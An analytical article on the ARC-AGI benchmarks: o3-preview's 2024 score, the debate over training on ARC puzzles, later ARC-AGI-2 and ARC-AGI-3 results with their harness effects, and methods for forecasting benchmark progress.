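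Other systems solved 9 of the 34 puzzles that o3-preview failed, although they scored far lower overall. Drori and colleagues ran 16 models and methods on the public evaluation set and counted a puzzle as solved if any of them got it right. Without o3, the combination reached 69.5%, compared with 53% for the best single method. The combined results are a best case, because nobody would know in advance which system to trust and the solutions to the public puzzles were online.

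When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 semi-private puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. Earlier answers were right more often, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. The model probably finished quickly on puzzles it could solve and kept writing on those it couldn't, so this pattern doesn't mean that longer reasoning causes mistakes.

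### Were the rules the intended ones?

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it. Mitchell raised this problem in December 2024, and she and her colleagues investigated it in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). They tested the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 test cases meant to be easy for people and built around the same 16 concepts as Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles. They asked each model for its rule in words as well as its grid, then sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that were wrong.

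In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude found. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fits the demonstrations but gave a wrong grid, and the colour numbers it uses are only an arbitrary code. In another puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to pick the second-smallest of the rarest numbers, which happened to give the right answer.

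With medium effort and the ability to run Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when given the puzzles as text, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. In their rules, the models mentioned cells, rows and values more often, while people mentioned objects and shapes.

The comparison with people is uncertain because about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids were too unclear to classify, and people worked from pictures, not digits. If only correct grids with the intended rule count, o3's score falls to about 55%. The human score falls to 68% if all the unclear rules were as intended, and to 54% if none were. The human lead could therefore be anywhere from about 13 points to nothing.

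A model may also state a rule it did not use, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. When they ran 48 test cases three times, the overall rates held steady, but only a little over half of the cases got the same classification each time. The puzzles were also simpler than ARC's, and the team did not test o3-preview. The results suggest that most of o3's correct answers relied on the intended idea, but a substantial minority did not.

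When the models received the puzzles as pictures, the score instead understated o3's ability to find rules. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right. With Python, it got 29.2% right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues tested understanding by giving models ten test grids for each puzzle instead of the usual one or two. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right but got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so on only about 1%, so on many puzzles it evidently had a rule that worked on every grid. On many others its rule worked on only some grids, which a single test grid can fail to reveal.

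The same researchers looked at the models' internal activity and found that it grouped puzzles by operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring objects, even when the rules and settings were quite different. The groups did not follow the concepts the puzzles were built around. The models apparently had general representations of what happens to an object, but weaker ones of the relations, such as inside and outside, that determine which object it happens to.

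## How much did training on ARC puzzles contribute?

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 ARC puzzles before ARC Prize tested it. None of them came from the semi-private set used for the headline scores, and the benchmark's rules allow this kind of training. But the earlier models on the same chart had no declared ARC training, so both the model and the declared ARC training changed between o1's score and o3-preview's.

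### What OpenAI disclosed

In a short note in the December announcement, ARC Prize explained that its chart labelled o3 "tuned" because OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set. It said OpenAI had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without ARC training, so it could not say how much the puzzles had helped.

The livestream presenters did not mention the 300 puzzles. In Coconote's machine transcript of the event, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt presents ARC as a test of learning new skills on the spot. One of OpenAI's presenters later calls ARC "a benchmark that we've been targeting". Someone then seems to partly retract this by saying that OpenAI did no specific work on it, but the transcript is garbled at that point. According to Willison's (2024) *Live blog*, written during the event, OpenAI's slide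 labelled the results only as the o1 and o3 series.

An OpenAI employee later confirmed that "targeting" meant only that the training data included part of the public training set, and called "tuned" a strange word for this because OpenAI had not made a separate ARC version of o3. Another employee said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of what o3 trained on, and that OpenAI had done no extra training on ARC or any other single subject at the end of training. Many contest entrants generated artificial ARC puzzles, but Chollet said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not.

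OpenAI has not said at what stage of training it used the puzzles. Practising on them in reinforcement learning would probably help the model solve new puzzles much more than having them in its pretraining text.

The number of ARC puzzles used in training is also slightly uncertain. In April 2025 ARC Prize wrote that the training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", not 75% of the public training set, as it had written in December. Read literally, this means 750 of the dataset's 1,000 puzzles, including at least 350 of the 400 in the public evaluation set, which would make o3-preview's scores on that set nearly meaningless. But the model failed 34 of those 400 puzzles with 1,024 samples each, which would be odd if it had trained on the answers to almost all of them. The April wording is probably a loose version of the December one.

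### The case that it hardly matters

The public training set is meant for training, as Chollet pointed out when he defended the result, and the contest entrants had all been free to use the same puzzles. The semi-private puzzles have their own rules, so a model can't score well on them by remembering the 300 training puzzles it has seen. The training puzzles are also easier than the ones o3-preview had to solve.

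Other teams had used far more ARC data and scored lower. The Cornell and MIT system used more than a thousand times as many puzzles as OpenAI and scored 47.5% on the semi-private set. Cole and Osman's main model solved only 5% of the private set when it answered directly. If ARC practice were enough to reach 75%, one of these teams should have reached it.

The best single programs in the 2024 contest scored about 55%, but the contest limited hardware, so their scores show only what ARC training could do for small models. An ensemble of programs built for ARC reached 81% on the private set, enough to match o3-preview's cheaper setting.

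### The case that it matters

Each ARC puzzle has a different rule, but if Pfister and Jud are right, all the rules combine operations from the same small set. A model trained on 300 solved puzzles can then learn which operations are common and how they tend to combine, even if a new puzzle's combination wasn't in its training data.

Such knowledge would help on the falling-cells puzzle. A model trained on examples of other falling objects would be more likely to try falling as the rule and to stack two cells in the same column.

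Solved puzzles are a better guide to what the test contains than Chollet's published list of prior knowledge, so the list wouldn't fully replace training on them. Pfister and Jud point out that several puzzles use logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, which the list does not mention, and that some use multiplication.

The puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training because OpenAI trained it on an enormous amount of material, nearly all of it unrelated to coloured grids. That fraction is a poor guide to the puzzles' effect, which depends on how much the model learned from them. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt the same 300 problems thousands of times. MindsAI's gains from test-time training show that a little relevant data can help a lot, although examples from the puzzle a model is about to solve are much more useful than 300 other puzzles.

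Several critics raised the issue within days. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, accepted that the test followed the benchmark's rules. But he complained that the video gave the impression that o3 had seen only a few examples per puzzle, as a person would, without first training on hundreds of solved puzzles. He also quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a system close to AGI would no longer need training on a specific task.

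Marcus also called the result disappointing because of the training, a judgment that is harder to justify. He wrote in the same post that nobody had tested the model without the ARC data. Without that test, the training could account for most of the gain or almost none of it.

In a footnote to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell also wondered whether o3 would do as well without training on the 300 puzzles. She objected more to the direction of the whole field. She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need little or no training on its puzzles, but the best 2024 contest entries had trained on them extensively.

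In *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called the score a very impressive leap, but said that practising ARC problems in advance would make the achievement easier. His point partly applies, since o3 had practised on 300 public puzzles, though these were easier and were not the ones in the test. Dietterich wanted to wait for someone to reproduce the result with an open-source system.

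As the defenders say, training on ARC puzzles was within the rules, and nothing suggests that OpenAI trained on the test. But the critics are right that following the rules doesn't make the scores comparable. ARC Prize had tested o1 and earlier models in the same way, so their scores form a reasonably consistent series. o3-preview's score doesn't fit that series because OpenAI had trained the model on ARC puzzles and the test used several samples per puzzle.

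### What the announcement compared

| | No declared ARC training | Trained on 300 ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o1, high setting | 35% | Not published |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | Not published | 75.7% |

The 41-point jump is the difference between diagonally opposite cells in this table. The left column would show how much better o3-preview was as a general model, and the bottom row would show how much training on ARC puzzles added, but each comparison needs a score that nobody has published.

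The effects of training on ARC puzzles and of better reasoning might also not simply add up. Three hundred puzzles might greatly help a model that can check its own ideas but do almost nothing for one that can't. In that case, it would make no sense to credit some of the points to the ARC puzzles and the rest to better reasoning.

The word "declared" is needed because the pretraining text for o1 and Claude probably included some of the public puzzles and solutions, although no one has said that their developers deliberately trained them on ARC.

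The size of the jump also depends on which version of o1 is the baseline. Knoop's list of scores, which Interconnects reproduced, gave about 50% for o1-pro, which reportedly pools several attempts. From that baseline, the jump was only about 26 points. The 50% score looks doubtful, though, because The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* later put o1-pro at roughly the level of a model that scored 21%.

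### The released model

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles. According to The Decoder, the puzzles left out of training included the public training set. ARC Prize tested this version on the same 100 semi-private puzzles, and it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

This is the nearest thing to the missing test, and it is not very near, because the two models differed in several other ways.

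| | o3-preview | Released o3 | Probable effect on the released model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC training | 300 public puzzles | None directly | Lower, by an unknown amount |
| Model | Not described | A different model, smaller according to The Decoder | Probably lower |
| Test-time compute | 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle | Less than o3-preview had | Lower |
| Input | Text only | Text and images | Unclear |
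| Final training | Not a product | Adapted for chat and product use | Unclear |
| Missing answers | None reported | 7 of 100 at medium | Lower, by at most 7 points |

ARC Prize marked the seven missing answers wrong, so 53% is the lowest possible score for the medium setting. The score would have been 60% if all seven had been right, and 57% if they had been right as often as the other 93. ARC Prize found that weaker settings also tended to fail the puzzles left unanswered at the high setting, so the true figure for medium is probably nearer to 53%.

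Even 60% is well below 75.7%. The gap between 53% and 75.7% is about 23 points, with a standard error of 6.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The smaller model and reduced computation probably account for some of the gap, so the 300 puzzles may have contributed less than 23 points. They could also have contributed more, because OpenAI had four more months to improve its methods and the released model may have been better in some respects.

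More computation clearly helped, since going from the low to the medium setting raised the released model's score by 12 points with no change in training. If the earlier estimate of 71% or 72% for a single o3-preview sample is roughly right, fewer samples would explain only a small part of the gap between the two models. Shorter chains of thought could explain more. o3-preview wrote about 56,000 tokens per sample, but ARC Prize's April report gave no comparable average for the released model.

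At medium reasoning effort, the released o3 scored 18 points higher than the best o1 setting, even with seven answers missing and no direct ARC training. The standard error is 6.9 points, so the gain is probably real. By June 2025, ARC Prize listed the released o3 at 60.8%, about 26 points above o1. A large part of the improvement since o1 therefore did not require OpenAI to train on ARC puzzles, unless o3 had learned much more about them from public text than o1 had.

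### Why the 82% doesn't count

At its high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and solved about 30 of them, so its 82% score doesn't show that it matched o3-preview. Its score on all 100 could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on how many of the other 63 it would have solved.

The missing answers differed from the ones that came back, because the model tended to answer the easier puzzles first and run out of time on the harder ones. The range therefore can't be narrowed in the usual way, by assuming that the two groups are alike.

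A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model solves 90% of the 50 easy puzzles in a set of 100 and 15% of the 50 hard ones, so its true score on the full set is 52.5%. If it runs out of time on most of the hard ones and returns 33 easy answers and 4 hard ones, it gets about 30 of the 37 right, or 82%. A model no better than the medium setting could have produced the 82% figure.

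OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did even better on this measure, getting 89% right at its high setting, but on only 29 puzzles. At the low and medium settings, where coverage was much better, it scored 21% and 42%, well below o3. ARC Prize kept both high-setting results off its leaderboard and asked people not to report them, describing them as an upper limit at best.

### The test that would settle it

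OpenAI could train two otherwise identical copies of o3-preview, one with the 300 puzzles and one without, then run both on the semi-private set with the same number of samples. Marcus wrote that the scientist Adan Becerra had asked for a result without the ARC data and that Chollet had publicly agreed.

A hundred puzzles would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If both copies scored around 75% on separate sets of 100 puzzles, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 6 points. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 600 puzzles per copy, or fewer if both copies were tested on the same puzzles. At ARC Prize's December 2025 price, 600 puzzles at the cheaper setting would cost about $16,000 per copy.

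Training the second copy would be the expensive part, but OpenAI might be able to avoid some of that cost. It built the released o3 without direct ARC training, either by training that model separately or by going back to a version from before it added the ARC puzzles. If it still has such a version of o3-preview, it could finish the training without the puzzles.

Even this test would measure only the effect of training on the 300 puzzles, because both copies would have been pretrained on the same text, including any ARC material in it. To find out how much that material contributed, the testers would need new puzzles that require the same kind of reasoning but look nothing like ARC. In December, Mitchell had proposed a similar test of whether systems could apply the same concepts outside ARC's grids.

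## Did the same pattern repeat on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3?

The pattern broadly repeated. The best commercial models started near zero on both harder versions and climbed steeply within a year. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after the o3 announcement, and the version of o3 that OpenAI sold that spring solved 3% of it. The best score rose to about 54% by December 2025, 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, and another reached 62.7% in early September.

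### Harder puzzles in the same format

Chollet and colleagues had started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, so they did not conceive it as a reply to o3. They kept the coloured grids, the demonstration pairs and the all-or-nothing marking. They wrote the new puzzles to resist the brute-force search that had worked on many of the old ones. They made the rules harder in four ways, which variants of the falling-cells puzzle can illustrate:

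- **Several rules at once.** The cells fall, and each also changes colour according to its column.
- **Dependent steps.** Each cell slides until it touches the one before it, so nobody can place the fifth cell without placing the first four.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The cells fall if the grid has a blue border and rise if it has a red one.
- **Symbols defined inside the puzzle.** A key in one corner determines the colours. In a real ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the key is a row of coloured rectangles with holes, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

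They also tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public in supervised sessions, paying $115 to $150 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each solved puzzle. A puzzle entered the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is based on this rule, so it does not describe a typical person. The average success rate per puzzle was 75%. Neither occupation nor mathematical background clearly predicted who did well.

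ARC-AGI-2's three evaluation sets have 120 puzzles each, and average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between them. Contest scores on the private set are therefore easier to compare with commercial models' scores on the semi-private set than they were on ARC-AGI-1.

### How far o3 fell

In the December 2024 announcement, Chollet had predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might push o3's score below 30% even with heavy computation, while a smart person would still score above 95%. The first half was right, but it badly understated the drop. These are the scores that Chollet and colleagues reported for May 2025, all on semi-private sets:

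| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 program | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, medium setting | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| icecuber's 2020 program | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Three percent of 120 puzzles is three or four puzzles. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise, so the scores in the right-hand column can't be used to rank these systems. ARC Prize's early estimate for o3-preview at its cheaper setting was about 4%, also below that threshold. None of these scores came from a run with anything like the 1,024 samples per puzzle of the expensive December run, so they don't test the "heavy computation" part of the forecast. The prediction about people is hard to judge because it was about a smart person, and the 75% average is for ordinary volunteers.

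A simple calculation shows how a model could fall this far and then recover quickly. Suppose that one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is like *n* independent ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the solver has to get all of them right. A system that scores *s* on the old set would then score *s*ⁿ on the new one. The released o3's two scores give

0.53ⁿ = 0.03, so *n* ≈ 5.5.

With that value, a system scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 should get about 21% on ARC-AGI-2, and one scoring 90% should get about 56%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% and about 54%. The fit is loose, and it depends on a 3% score that is mostly noise. Even so, an ordinary improvement on single rules could produce a very steep rise on puzzles that combine several.

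### The climb, and what it cost

Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% in late 2025 at $0.81 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The startup Poetiq then added a harness, which is software that controls a model's input and what happens to its output. Poetiq's harness runs a refinement loop in which the model proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries to improve it. This raised the score by 23 points to 54% and multiplied the cost by 38, to $31 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro reached about the same score in December 2025 without an outside harness. An updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, scored 84.6% in February 2026.

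Progress was slower on Kaggle, where the rules limited each entry to four modest graphics chips and 12 hours for 240 puzzles. An NVIDIA team won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 per puzzle. It extended the ARChitects' test-time training and generated large amounts of artificial training data. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI third with 12.64%. The ARChitects' 2024 program scored 2.5% on the semi-private set, so entries with little hardware also improved a lot within a year.

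Some very small networks also did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the contest's paper prize, has 7 million parameters and no language pretraining. It improves a draft answer in up to 16 rounds, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It scored higher than the full o1 on ARC-AGI-1, which counts against reading that benchmark as a measure of general reasoning.

Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize in 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year for these puzzles on Kaggle, so the organisers will give the grand prize to the top score, whatever it is. Entries closed on 2 November 2026, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December.

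### Forecasts for 2025

Good Judgment Open's forecasters gave a 54% chance to the range that contained the winning Kaggle score. A year earlier, they had given the correct range 2%. The question was narrow, since it concerned one contest with fixed hardware.

In autumn 2025, a Manifold market put the chance that the top score would reach 50% that year at 6%. That estimate was reasonable if the market counted only Kaggle entries, the best of which scored 24%. It was far too low if the market counted any system that ARC Prize had tested, because two of those passed 50% before the end of the year. The same confusion over which score counts had misled forecasters in 2024.

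### Had the models practised?

ARC Prize is skeptical of the later ARC-AGI-2 scores. Its technical report on the 2025 contest argues that AI companies' models had overfitted both static benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. This could happen without any company seeing the hidden puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden one will usually resemble something the model has practised.

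ARC Prize's evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The test prompt didn't mention ARC or specify which colour each digit stood for, but Gemini wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the ARC convention. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not that Google trained it on artificial puzzles, since the convention also appears in public code and discussion. ARC Prize says it can't tell how much the familiarity helped.

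### Games with no instructions

The third version replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

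The older puzzles gave the solver all the evidence at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to collect evidence by acting, work out a goal and remember what it has learned. The benchmark's makers also designed the private games to be unlike the public ones, because they blamed the overfitting on how similar the old public and hidden sets were.

The claim that people solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 has the same weakness as the one for ARC-AGI-2. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level.

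The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions (roughly the median among people who finished it) and the AI system takes *a*, the level score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

Using twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Using ten times as many would earn 1%, but testers stop a run at five times the baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5.

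Suppose an agent finishes three of five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, in 10, 20 and 50 actions. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 4%, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04 + 0 + 0) / 15 ≈ 10.8%.

It finished more than half the levels but earned about a tenth of the credit. Under this scoring, inefficient systems stay near zero, and scores rise steeply once systems play efficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

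### From 0.50% to 62.7%

These scores all come from the semi-private games, under the plain test setup that ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The score rose about 125-fold in under six months. GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $26,000, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

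ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra under a different setup, called the Provider Adapter, and this is the score that spread widely. The two setups differ in memory.

The Standard harness passes a model's visible replies from one turn to the next but discards its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 screens.

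OpenAI changed two settings so that the system kept the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarised a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that its own products used these settings, so the official scores had understated its model. The Provider Adapter likewise lets each model use the memory features its maker built for it.

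Astra's results at each reasoning setting show how much memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
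| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. Under the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the two figures come from different tests, and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. 62.7% is also the right number for tracking progress since March, but 99.9% is probably a better measure of what Astra can do in ordinary use, since nobody would deliberately run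 it without its memory.

ARC Prize originally said that its official leaderboard would use no special harness. The reason is clear from its early tests. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The harness had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter because it preserves the model's own thoughts and adds no advice about the games. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

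Scores on the public games deserve little weight. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source harness, claims 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%.

ARC Prize had expected its focus on actions to keep people ahead, because it thought that even an AI that finished a game might need far more exploration than a person. But with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people.

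### The games on one graphics chip

The 2026 Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-3 limits each entry to one graphics chip and nine hours, with no internet access. The leading entry at the end of June was The Duck, from the research company Tufa Labs. It uses a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools had made the model worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see pictures of the board.

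The Duck scored 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden games. In the autumn, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reported an official score of 16.53 under the same limits, up from 0.27 for Banwait's first attempt. His program converts each screen into a list of objects and their spatial relations before the model sees it. It labels its guesses about what an object does as guesses and includes an easy test for each.

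Banwait concluded that models fail at these games mainly because they misread the screen. In a test he ran once, he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as rows of numbers, and it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. Given a picture instead, it finished in 12 to 24. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite from the 97.1% result, because the model played well in that harness while receiving its information through the same interface. Both can be partly right, since a good strategy may tell a model which parts of the screen to look at.

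### Faster falls, or gains that did not carry over?

AI systems took about five years to pass 85% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1, and about eleven months to come within half a percentage point of 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. One reading is that AI systems are getting better at unfamiliar problems at an increasing rate, and that each new test stays difficult for less time.

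The three periods are not equally informative. Few people worked on ARC in its early years, but four leading AI companies reported their ARC-AGI scores in 2025. Models also seem to solve a test faster if they were already close to solving it when it was released.

Others can point out that a high score on one version has been a poor guide to the score on the next. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on ARC-AGI-1 and, a few weeks later, 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and 0.40% on the same two tests. If those models had acquired a general ability to learn new rules, some of it should have shown up in simple games that untrained people can finish.

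These drops are real, but they make the failure look worse than it was. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so scores on a new version start low almost by design. On ARC-AGI-3, squared scoring and the harness's limited memory lowered scores further. In OpenAI's experiment, the combination of keeping the reasoning and summarising the history nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games.

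The evidence fits a combination of the two. Each model's gains were narrower than its score suggested, and the next generation then acquired much of what had been missing. If companies trained on large numbers of lookalike tasks, the speed of this progress mostly reflects how quickly they can prepare for a known test. ARC Prize thinks this happened with the static puzzles. It did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, though that would be harder to do because the private set differs from the public games.

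ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* was already reviewing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in early December 2026.

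## What does a flat benchmark curve tell a forecaster?

Language models that answered directly went from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 to 5% in mid-2024. A forecaster extrapolating from those scores that summer would have predicted a score of 85% somewhere between 2028 and 2088, depending on which simple rule they used. o3-preview reached that score in December 2024.

### Extending the line

The crudest method is to draw a straight line. Five points in four years is 1.25 points a year, and the remaining 80 points would then take

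80 ÷ 1.25 = 64 years,

which puts a score of 85% in 2088.

The two ends of that line come from different sets of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-3's zero on the public evaluation set, where GPT-4o scored 9%. The 5% is GPT-4o's score on the semi-private set. Using the public set for both ends gives 2.25 points a year and a wait of 34 years, although part of GPT-4o's 9% may come from solutions it had seen online.

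A straight line is also a poor guide to how percentage scores grow, because steady improvement looks flat at the bottom of the scale, as Patel argued in June 2024. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the pace of AI progress, later blamed this effect for some of his own forecasts being too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he wrote that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

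One way to allow for this is to use the odds, the ratio of solved puzzles to unsolved ones, and assume that they grow by the same factor every year. The odds are about 0.1 to 1 at a score of 9% and 5.7 to 1 at 85%, so GPT-4o's odds had to grow 57-fold to reach 85%. The time this takes depends on how fast the odds had been growing since GPT-3, which is uncertain because GPT-3 scored zero. A model that can solve 0.75% of such puzzles will still fail all 400 about one time in twenty, so GPT-3's true rate could have been anything up to 0.75%.

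| Method | Assumed rise, 2020 to mid-2024 | Years from mid-2024 to 85% | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, different puzzle sets | 0% to 5% | 64 | 2088 |
| Straight line, public evaluation set | 0% to 9% | 34 | 2058 |
| Steady growth in odds | 0.75% to 9% | 6.3 | Late 2030 |
| Steady growth in odds | 0.1% to 9% | 3.5 | Around the start of 2028 |

The forecast date for reaching 85% varies by sixty years depending on choices that four years of scores are too few to settle, and even the earliest date was three years too late. Extrapolating from purpose-built programs instead would not have helped much. Their best score rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% in 2023, or 4.3 points a year, and at that rate it would reach 85% in about 2035.

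### The longer it takes

Knoop's rule of thumb, "the longer it takes, the longer it takes", can be written as a formula. Suppose a forecaster comes across an unsolved problem at a random moment in its unsolved life. That moment is as likely to fall in the first tenth of the problem's life as in the last tenth, or in any other. If the problem has gone unsolved for *t* years, the chance that it stays unsolved for at least *s* more is then

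*P* = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

Chollet published ARC in November 2019, so *t* was about 4.6 years when the million-dollar contest opened. The formula gives a 4.6 / 5.1 = 90% chance that ARC would stay unsolved for the next six months, and so a 10% chance of a solution. The chance of a solution rises to 18% within a year and 50% by early 2029.

This is a much better forecast than the straight line. It fits Knoop's expectation that ARC would take years, but gives a nearly one-in-five chance of a solution within twelve months. One event with a 10% chance is not enough to refute the forecast.

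A forecast based only on how long a problem has gone unsolved ignores everything else about the problem, and it depends on how that time is measured. Few people worked on ARC in the early years, so a forecaster might prefer to measure effort instead of years, with prize money as a rough proxy. The first three contests offered $220,000 in total, and the 2024 contest offered $1.1 million. Measured in dollars, the chance that ARC would go unsolved through the 2024 contest was 220 / (220 + 1,100) = 17%, which left an 83% chance that someone would solve it. Nobody did. OpenAI reached 85% on the semi-private set about six weeks after the contest closed, but could not have claimed the prize.

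### Two explanations for the same scores

A forecaster in mid-2024 had at least three possibilities to weigh. If larger pretrained models were enough, scores would climb as the models grew. If ARC needed one missing ingredient, scores would stay near zero until somebody found it and then rise quickly. ARC might also stay hard for decades.

To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers here are illustrative.

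| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of near-zero scores for four years | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models are enough | 40% | 5% | 0.02 | 4% |
| One missing ingredient | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 48% |
| Hard for decades | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 48% |

Four years of near-zero scores on ARC-AGI almost rule out the idea that larger models were enough. But a forecaster could not tell from those scores whether models lacked some ingredient or the benchmark would take decades to solve, because directly prompted models would score near zero in both cases. Another year or two of the same scores would not have settled the question.

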